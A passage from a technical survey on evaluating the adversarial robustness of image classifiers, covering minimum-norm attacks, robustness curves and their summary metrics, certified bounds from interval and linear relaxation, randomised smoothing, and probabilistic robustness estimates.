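where x + δ must still be a valid image. If the model already misclassifies x, no change is needed and the distance is zero.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly different definition. Its "pointwise robustness" is the distance to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The two definitions give the same distance for correctly classified images, but pointwise robustness is usually positive for misclassified ones. By this measure, a model that labels every image "cat" would be infinitely robust because its prediction never changes. Setting the distance to zero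 for misclassified images avoids this.

### How a minimum-norm attack searches

A minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest change that causes an error. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain why this is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. PGD can use a simple projection to keep the change within a size limit, but a minimum-norm attack has to satisfy a condition on the model's prediction, for which no simple projection exists.

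Szegedy and colleagues, and later Carlini and Wagner, worked around the problem by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and a classification term. The image stays correctly classified if the classification term has too little weight, and the change is larger than necessary if it has too much. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight for Carlini and Wagner's attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore has to search for each image's weight, and it took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images.

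Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN, needs no such weight. It keeps a limit on the size of the change, raises the limit while the model is still right and lowers it once the model is wrong. DDN got through 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, but it works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, works with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means a misclassification. Starting from the original image, FMN repeats these steps:

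1. Compute the margin and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Update the limit ε.
   - If the search has not yet found an error, estimate the remaining distance to the decision boundary as the margin divided by the size of the gradient. Set ε to the size of the current change plus this estimate.
   - If the current image is misclassified, save the change if it is the smallest so far, and multiply ε by 1 − γ to look for a smaller one. The limit may never exceed the smallest harmful change found.
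   - If the current image is correctly classified but an earlier one was not, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. Move the pixels a step of length α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Project the change back to size ε if it is too large, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

Both γ and α shrink during the run, so the search crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. At the end, FMN returns the smallest harmful change it saved.

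Suppose an image has a margin of 3, with distances measured in the ℓ∞ norm in units of 1/255. If the model were linear, moving every pixel by one unit in the harmful direction would lower the margin by 0.5, so the first estimate of the distance is 3/0.5 = 6. The model isn't linear, so the image may still be correctly classified at 6, and a new estimate might raise the limit to 7. If the attack finds an error at 7 and γ is 0.1, it next tries 6.3. If the model is right again at 6.3 and γ has shrunk to 0.08, the attack tries about 6.8.

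*HO-FMN* (2024), a later study of FMN's settings, describes a version with no limit on the size of the change until the search first finds an error. Pintor and colleagues also allow the search to start from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search brings it close to the boundary. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN found smaller changes than earlier attacks for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and found them faster. For ℓ2 it was about as good as the best existing attacks.

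### Why the measured distance is too large

Any change that the attack returns makes the model fail, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the true minimal distance. The true distance can easily be smaller, because the search follows local slopes and can settle at a point on the boundary from which no small move helps, even though a nearer error lies in another direction. Misleading gradients can make the overestimate worse. FMN's first estimate divides by the size of the gradient, so it is enormous when the model is nearly flat. A large measured distance is therefore as suspect as a high robust accuracy and needs the same checks.

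Bastani and colleagues showed that measuring robustness with a single attack can mislead. They estimated distances with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for the nearest error inside the region around the image where no ReLU switches on or off, since the network is linear there. This misses errors outside the region, so it also overestimates the distance, but by less than the search method of Szegedy and colleagues did. Bastani and colleagues then trained an MNIST network further on adversarial inputs from the older search. The network had become more robust when measured with that search, but not when measured with the linear program.

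To bound the distance from below, researchers need a proof, and the certified radius in the next section supplies one.

### From distances to a robustness curve

A model withstands a budget ε on an image exactly when the image's distance is greater than ε. With distances d₁, …, dₙ for n test images, robust accuracy is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_i > \varepsilon\}.$$

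The robustness curve shows, for each ε, the fraction of inputs whose nearest error is farther away than ε. It starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows. Measured distances are either exact or too large, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every ε.

PGD has to run again for each new budget, whereas one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. However, the minimum-norm attack could be weaker at the budget that matters most. Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack at its standard budgets, on the same 13 test models as before. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensemble gave a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average under ℓ2, so it was the stronger attack. Under ℓ∞ its robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher, so it was slightly weaker.

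Running an attack for longer can only lower a model's measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues use early results to reject weak models. In one ℓ∞ comparison, a new model's curve after 4,000 passes was already below an established model's curve after 12,000, so attacking the new model further could not have reversed the order. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it.

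Two made-up models show how much a curve can contain. Each has ten test images, with these distances in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 2, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12
- Model B: 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
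| Model B | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A is ahead or level at every budget below 10, and B is ahead from 10 until both curves reach zero at 20.

### What each summary rewards

People who want to rank models usually reduce the curve to one number, and the choice of number can decide the winner:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8 | 80% | 50% | A |
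| Robust accuracy at 12 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median distance | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| Mean distance | 8.4 | 9.5 | B |
| Adversarial frequency at 8 | 20% | 50% | A |
| Adversarial severity at 8 | 1 | 3 | B |

Robust accuracy at one budget is the share of images whose distance to the nearest error exceeds that budget, and it doesn't measure by how much. Eight of A's images have distances between 9 and 12, so A's robust accuracy is very high at a budget of 8 and zero at 12. Robust accuracy at 8 is the right measure if the threat model fixes the attacker's limit at 8, but usually the limit is a convention.

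The median depends only on the middle of the list. If B's most robust image had a distance of 200, B's median would still be 9.5. This makes the median useful when attacks sometimes fail. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), which sets out the rules of a competition between attacks and defences, scored each model by the median ℓ2 distance. For each image it used the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks found, or a cautious upper bound if they all failed.

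The mean weights every unit of distance equally, so an extra 10 units on an image that was already safe count as much as one extra unit on each of ten fragile images. B has the higher mean because its best images are very robust, even though half of its images fail at 8. A single failed attack can also distort the mean. If a search stalled on A's last image and returned 100 instead of 12, A's mean would jump from 8.4 to 17.2, while its median would still be 10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, reports that its winning entry in the same competition beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance, although the competition's rules specify the median.

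The mean distance equals the area under the whole robustness curve when misclassified images count as zero. Each image contributes 1/n to the height of the curve from budget 0 up to its own distance dᵢ, which is a strip of area dᵢ/n. Adding the strips gives

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

For model A, the curve is at 90% over a width of 2, 80% over 7, 60% over 1, 30% over 1 and 10% over 1. The area under the curve is 1.8 + 5.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 8.4, which equals the mean.

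Computing the area only up to a maximum budget is equivalent to capping every distance at that maximum. With a maximum of 8, the area is 6.6 for A and 5.5 for B, so A scores higher. B scores higher only if the maximum is above about 14.3. A score based on the area therefore still depends on the chosen maximum unless it covers the whole curve.

Adversarial frequency and severity come from Bastani and colleagues. The frequency is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε, and the severity is the average distance among those inputs:

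$$\phi(\varepsilon) = P(d\le\varepsilon), \qquad \mu(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\,d \mid d\le\varepsilon\,].$$

If inputs the model already misclassifies are given a distance of zero, the frequency is one minus robust accuracy. The severity is the average distance over the inputs where the model fails, and a smaller number is worse. At budget 8, A fails on two images, with distances 0 and 2, so its severity is 1. B fails on five images, with an average distance of 3. A therefore fails less often than B, but its failures require smaller perturbations on average.

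Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as usually more important than severity and suggest using severity to separate models with similar frequencies. Severity can mislead on its own because the set of failures changes. If the distance for B's fifth image rose from 7 to 9, that image would no longer count as a failure at 8. The severity would drop from 3 to 2, which looks worse, although no image had become easier to attack.

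The ranking also depends on whether the evaluation includes images that the networks already misclassify. Leaving them out changes the medians to 10 for A and 13 for B, which reverses the ranking because B misclassifies more images than A.

### What comparisons at a single budget miss

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing scores at a single budget with the curve. They plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise as the budget grows. They also define a margin curve, which starts at zero error for any model because it uses the distance to a change of prediction, as Bastani and colleagues do.

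Their main results concern how the choice of norm affects the margin curve. For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every distance by the same constant, which rescales the curve without changing its shape. With weights of 3 and 4, for instance, a point with a score of 10 is 10/5 = 2 from the boundary in ℓ2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in ℓ∞, and doubling the score doubles both distances. With a curved boundary, the shape can change too. Göpfert and colleagues placed a set of points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. In ℓ2, all the points fail at the same budget, while in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ they fail a few at a time as the budget grows.

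They also point out that robustness to an ℓ∞ budget implies robustness to the same budget in any other ℓp norm. This helps little in practice, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a small fraction of the usual ℓ2 budget.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested whether the curves of real models cross. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using PGD for the ℓ∞ norm. Converted from errors to robust accuracy, their results were:

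| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wong and Kolter's training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four robust methods at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but its 5-point lead over Wong and Kolter's method becomes a 19-point deficit, a change far too large to be sampling error. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so none would have seemed an unusual choice. Scionis and colleagues have since found similar reversals among much stronger models.

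Testing at a few more budgets does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no values in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and the other does better at every budget on the second. The proof uses artificial data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, five for a handful, and five for a wide range.

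The curve can also reveal that training has fitted a model to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that two of their networks, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, had curves that changed slope at about 0.1. The researchers suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough to clear the budget. Model A has the same pattern, with most of its distances just above 8. A change of slope justifies a closer look but doesn't prove overfitting.

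A curve that covers every budget still needs a limit on which budgets matter. To find this limit, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They treat these distances as the point where accuracy and robustness must conflict, but the conflict begins at half the distance, because an image midway between the two is then within reach of both and can have only one predicted label. For the traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255, so a budget of 8/255, which is routine for CIFAR-10, is close to the limit. Robust accuracy beyond the limit has no clear value, but it still raises the mean distance.

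### Adding the model's confidence

Later proposals add information to the curve. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) object that robust accuracy counts a barely correct prediction the same as a confident one. For each budget, they find the attack that most reduces the gap between the probability of the correct class and the highest other probability, counting the gap as zero once the model is wrong. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this gap as the budget grows from zero to ε, which they approximate using ten budgets. If the gap were always 1 for a correct prediction, the hypervolume would equal the mean distance to the nearest error, with distances above ε counted as ε.

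Hypervolume can separate models that have nearly the same robust accuracy. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues' network had 76.28% robust accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.725, while a competing network with the same architecture had 76.34% and 0.589. This difference probably does not reflect robustness, because when Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from their training data, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 54.70% to 40.84% but hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute the rise to overconfidence and recommend reporting both measures.

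Overconfidence is easy to produce deliberately. Multiplying all the scores by 100, which stalls PGD with cross-entropy loss, leaves every minimal distance unchanged. But it also pushes the probability gap towards 1 on inputs the network classifies correctly, which raises the hypervolume.

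## Computing guaranteed bounds

Researchers need a proof for each image that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction to get an accuracy figure that no later attack can lower. The certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and has this guarantee for. Bound propagation gives the guarantee with certainty by calculating limits on the network's scores. Randomised smoothing gives it with a stated confidence, for a classifier built from the original network.

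### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The correct class gets the score h₁ and the wrong class gets h₂ + 5. For the input (6, 5) the scores are 11 and 6, so the network is right by a margin of 5. Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to 2. IBP then works forward:

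1. The inputs lie in the ranges x₁ ∈ [4, 8] and x₂ ∈ [3, 7].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 4 + 3 = 7 and 8 + 7 = 15. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 4 − 7 = −3 and 8 − 3 = 5.
3. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ ∈ [7, 15] and h₂ ∈ [0, 5].
4. The correct class scores at least 7 and the wrong class at most 10.

The guaranteed margin is 7 − 10 = −3, which is inconclusive because only a positive margin would prove robustness. The bound is loose because IBP treats the two units as independent. h₁ reaches 7 only at the input (4, 3) and h₂ reaches 5 only at (8, 3), so no single input produces both values.

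IBP takes very little computation, equivalent to two forward passes through the network according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019). The ranges can become far too wide in a network that was not trained for IBP. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) addressed this by including the worst-case scores in the training loss, so that the network adapts until the bounds are tight. Training starts with the ordinary loss, then slowly increases both the budget and the weight on the worst-case loss. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation*, the result is sensitive to this schedule, and finding a good one for a new dataset can take many experiments.

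### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The other unit is uncertain, since x₁ − x₂ runs from −3 to 5 and the ReLU bends at zero. On that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two endpoints, which gives h₂ ≤ ⅝(x₁ − x₂ + 3). Substituting this line for h₂ gives

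$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac58(x_1-x_2+3)-5\;=\;0.375x_1+1.625x_2-6.875.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at (4, 3), where it is −0.5. That is much better than −3, but still not a proof.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem at the uncertain unit:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 5, which is at least 2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 5, which is at least 1.

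The bound is positive in both cases, so the network is robust on this input. The second bound is exact, because the attacker can reach a margin of 1 at (6, 3).

A real network may have thousands of uncertain units. A verifier bounds each branch, drops the ones it has proved and splits the rest. It may also disprove the property by finding an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of its straight lines and using the condition that defines each branch. In the first branch above, using x₁ ≤ x₂ raises the bound from 2 to 3.

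### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Organisers of an annual competition run verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of these problems concern small controllers rather than image classifiers.

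For image classifiers, the most informative results come from six convolutional networks trained with a method based on interval bounds. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column below is the total of certified and undecided images, which is the highest robust accuracy the network could have on the test set. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | No attack | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
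|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

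So verifiers can handle the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and leave few images undecided, but only on networks trained for it, and that training greatly reduces their accuracy on unperturbed images. Splitting matters a lot on harder images. The competition used 60 problems from these six networks, many chosen because they had taken α,β-CROWN a long time. A simple baseline that runs PGD and then linear relaxation, without splitting, proved none of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. Each tool found 11 counterexamples.

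The largest network in the competition was a 138-million-parameter ImageNet classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems. Some of those problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, and 18 problems are far too few to establish a certified accuracy at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, had already removed images that basic linear relaxation could prove robust.

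How hard a network is to verify depends on its architecture as well as its size. Two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each were harder for most tools, even at a radius of 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but false proofs would be hard to detect on this set because its designers had already removed images on which a long PGD attack succeeded.

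A certificate can be wrong if the program that produced it is flawed. On one benchmark with hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, α,β-CROWN received one penalty for a wrong answer. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in finite precision, so rounding can change the network's prediction for an image very close to the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of making verifiers output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

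### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

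The noise changes every pixel value by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ. If f gives the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns the same class for every change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only the value of p. The worst case turns out to be a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the image towards that boundary reduces the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for instance, a change of length 0.4 leaves the top class with at least 68%, and the guarantee runs out at about 0.64:

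| Probability p of the top class | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

In the two-class case, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, although a particular network may well be more robust than its certificate. With more classes, an upper bound on the runner-up's probability can increase the certified radius. The full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the top class's probability and p_B is the runner-up's. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. For example, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give a radius of about 0.15 at σ = 0.5, where the simpler formula certifies nothing.

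Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count, calculate a lower confidence limit for p with an error rate of α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, certify the radius it gives. Otherwise abstain.

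If the candidate appears 90,000 times, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. The chance of certifying a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image. Over 10,000 images, that allows for up to ten wrong certificates on average, too few to matter much for certified accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so deploying the base classifier f by itself gives no certified protection. Running g requires sampling, and an attacker can push the top two classes so close to a tie that the prediction procedure keeps abstaining, even inside the certified radius.

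In return, the method works with networks of any size. On ImageNet, using a standard 50-layer network as the base, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They used 500 test images, so the first figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The radii are small when converted to ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of about 3/255.

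The noise level σ has to suit the radius of interest. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifier with 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 had an ordinary accuracy of only 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also describes how a class's narrow regions shrink and vanish from the smoothed classifier as σ grows. Certified radii therefore grow with σ at first and then fall.

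### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often reduce the results to the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean radius over the test set, where misclassified images count as zero:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\mathbf 1\{g(x_i)=y_i\}.$$

Like the mean minimal distance, the ACR can let a few very robust images make up for many fragile ones. Smoothing makes this worse because the radius grows extremely fast as p approaches 1, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. With 100,000 samples and an error rate of 0.001, an image whose noisy copies are all classified correctly has a certified radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5, three times the radius at p = 0.9. An image with p below one half adds nothing, so raising its p from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on the average.

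They illustrate this with a dataset split evenly between two classes. One classifier always answers with the same class, so it is wrong on half the images and perfectly stable on the rest. The other gives the correct class to 90% of noisy copies of every image. At σ = 1, which of them has the higher ACR depends on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per image | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
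| ACR, always the same class | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
| ACR, 90% correct on every image | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 its ACR is about 1.9, while the other can never exceed 1.28.

Real training methods show a milder form of the same effect. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for three methods: plain training on noisy images; CAT-RS, which had the best ACR among earlier methods; and a method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit the metric. Their method discards hard images during training and concentrates on easy ones.

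| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest average certified radius (ACR) and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. This matters for published results because, of ten surveyed papers that customised the model and claimed a new best result, seven based the claim on ACR without improving accuracy at every radius.

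Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If all papers use the same number of samples and error rate, they should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each radius. If these settings vary, papers should report the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 copies of each image. If one model has more images than another above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of samples.

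The first replacement also gives a fairer view of the methods that ACR had favoured. When each method uses its best σ, plain noise training beats CAT-RS at radius 0 (81.3% to 76.3%), but CAT-RS is ahead at 0.25 (68.1% to 66.7%) and far ahead at 1.0 (38.5% to 23.8%). Some of the progress was therefore real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

### Estimates that are not certificates

Certificates take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for similar measures that take less. The best known is the CLEVER score, introduced by Weng and colleagues in 2018. Suppose the margin between the correct class and another class is 3, and it falls by at most 6 per unit of change to the image. Then no change shorter than 3/6 = 0.5 can cause an error. Knowing the margin's largest slope near an image, called the local Lipschitz constant, would therefore give a proof. CLEVER estimates this constant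 statistically from gradients at random points around the image, so its score is not a certificate.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the input before it reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the rounding hardly changes the image, and the network remains about as easy to fool. But the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER estimates a slope of zero and gives the network an extremely high robustness score. This is gradient masking, which also makes weak attacks fail.

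Goodfellow adapts the example to satisfy CLEVER's assumption that the function has no jumps by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. Random points can still miss the ramps with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. He also points out that ordinary computer rounding can produce zero gradients, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) is the CLEVER developers' reply to Goodfellow. They calculate gradients from the scores before the final squashing function, so saturation in that function cannot hide the slope. They also sample many points around each image, so some are likely to fall outside a region of masked gradients. They accepted that layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, remained a concern and treated them separately. These methods make accidental failures less likely, but Goodfellow's main point stands, because a high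 CLEVER score still cannot rule out a steep slope that the sample missed.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) describes a faster form of smoothing, in which models predict the certified radius instead of classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image, but the predictions are not guaranteed. For radii of at least 0.25, the prediction exceeded the sampled radius on roughly a fifth of the test images, by about 27% to 37% on average. Some of these predictions may be correct, because the true radius may be larger than the sampled one. The predictions can help to choose which images to certify first.

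### Reading the interval

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy on the test set only if they describe the same classifier, images, norm and perturbation budget. This is easy to get wrong with smoothing, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and an attack on the base classifier f does not give an upper bound on g's robust accuracy.

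The width of the interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the share of images that the verifier could not prove robust and the attack could not get misclassified. This width reflects the limits of the verifier and the attack, so a low certified accuracy can come from a fragile model or from loose bounds.

We can tell which of two models is more robust on a test set only when their intervals for robust accuracy do not overlap. For the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, CNN-7 has a higher certified accuracy than the wide version (66.04% against 60.28%), but the wide version's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, against 72.62% for CNN-7, so either could be more robust. The intervals also overlap at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, so certified accuracy alone is not enough to rank any of these pairs.

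Comparisons also need caution when a model has only one of the two bounds. CNN-7's robust accuracy at 8/255 lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The RobustBench leader of March 2021 had 66.56% under AutoAttack at that budget, but this is an upper bound, and the model has no comparable certified lower bound. It is probably more robust than CNN-7, given how many attacks it withstood, but the evidence for CNN-7's 35.49% is stronger because that figure is certified. Someone who needs assurance against future attacks may reasonably prefer CNN-7.

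## Estimating how likely a perturbation is to cause an error

Robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted change causes an error, not on how many do. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image but would still have 0% robust accuracy, the same as no defence at all. To capture this difference, several measures estimate how much of the permitted region causes errors.

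### Probabilistic robustness

The probabilistic robustness of an image x with correct label y is the probability that the model classifies it correctly after a random change:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,y)=P_{\delta\sim\nu}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here ν is the distribution of perturbations, such as uniform noise within an ℓ∞ budget. The failure probability p is one minus this quantity.

A worst-case measure needs only a set of allowed perturbations, but the probability of an error also depends on how likely each perturbation is. The choice of distribution can change the result considerably. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on images it had classified correctly. At a radius of 0.1, the network stayed correct with an average probability of 61.7% under uniform noise and 44.2% under Gaussian noise. A reported probability therefore can't be interpreted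 without knowing the distribution used.

### Why random changes rarely reach the boundary

Suppose an image lies 0.5 from a flat decision boundary in ℓ2. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change of length 0.5. A random change is almost entirely parallel to the boundary, so in a colour image with 3,072 values it is about 55 times less effective, as in the linear model described earlier. At a length of about 28, a random change's movement towards or away from the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16% of such changes cross the boundary. A change that large would wreck the image, because it moves a typical pixel value by about half its range. At length 10 about 0.3% cross, and at length 5 about one in 70 million.

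This geometry makes probabilistic robustness much easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds of points, with random changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. A classifier that must withstand every change has to allow for a shift of ε towards the boundary. If 1% of the changes may cause errors, it has to allow for a shift of only about 0.04ε in 3,072 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness approaches zero if any fixed, non-zero fraction of changes may cause errors, but not if every change must be withstood.

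### Estimating rare failures

The simplest way to estimate p, the probability that a random perturbation causes an error, is to classify n randomly perturbed copies of the image and calculate the fraction misclassified. The relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes around 100/p samples. That is 10,000 samples if p is 1%, and 100 million if p is one in a million. If n samples produce no errors, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

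Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, an older method for rare events, to reach much smaller probabilities. They give each changed image a value s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. An error means that s is zero or more. The method approaches zero in stages:

1. Draw N random changes from ν and compute s for each.
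2. Set a level at the value of s that the top 10% reach, or at zero if that value is above zero.
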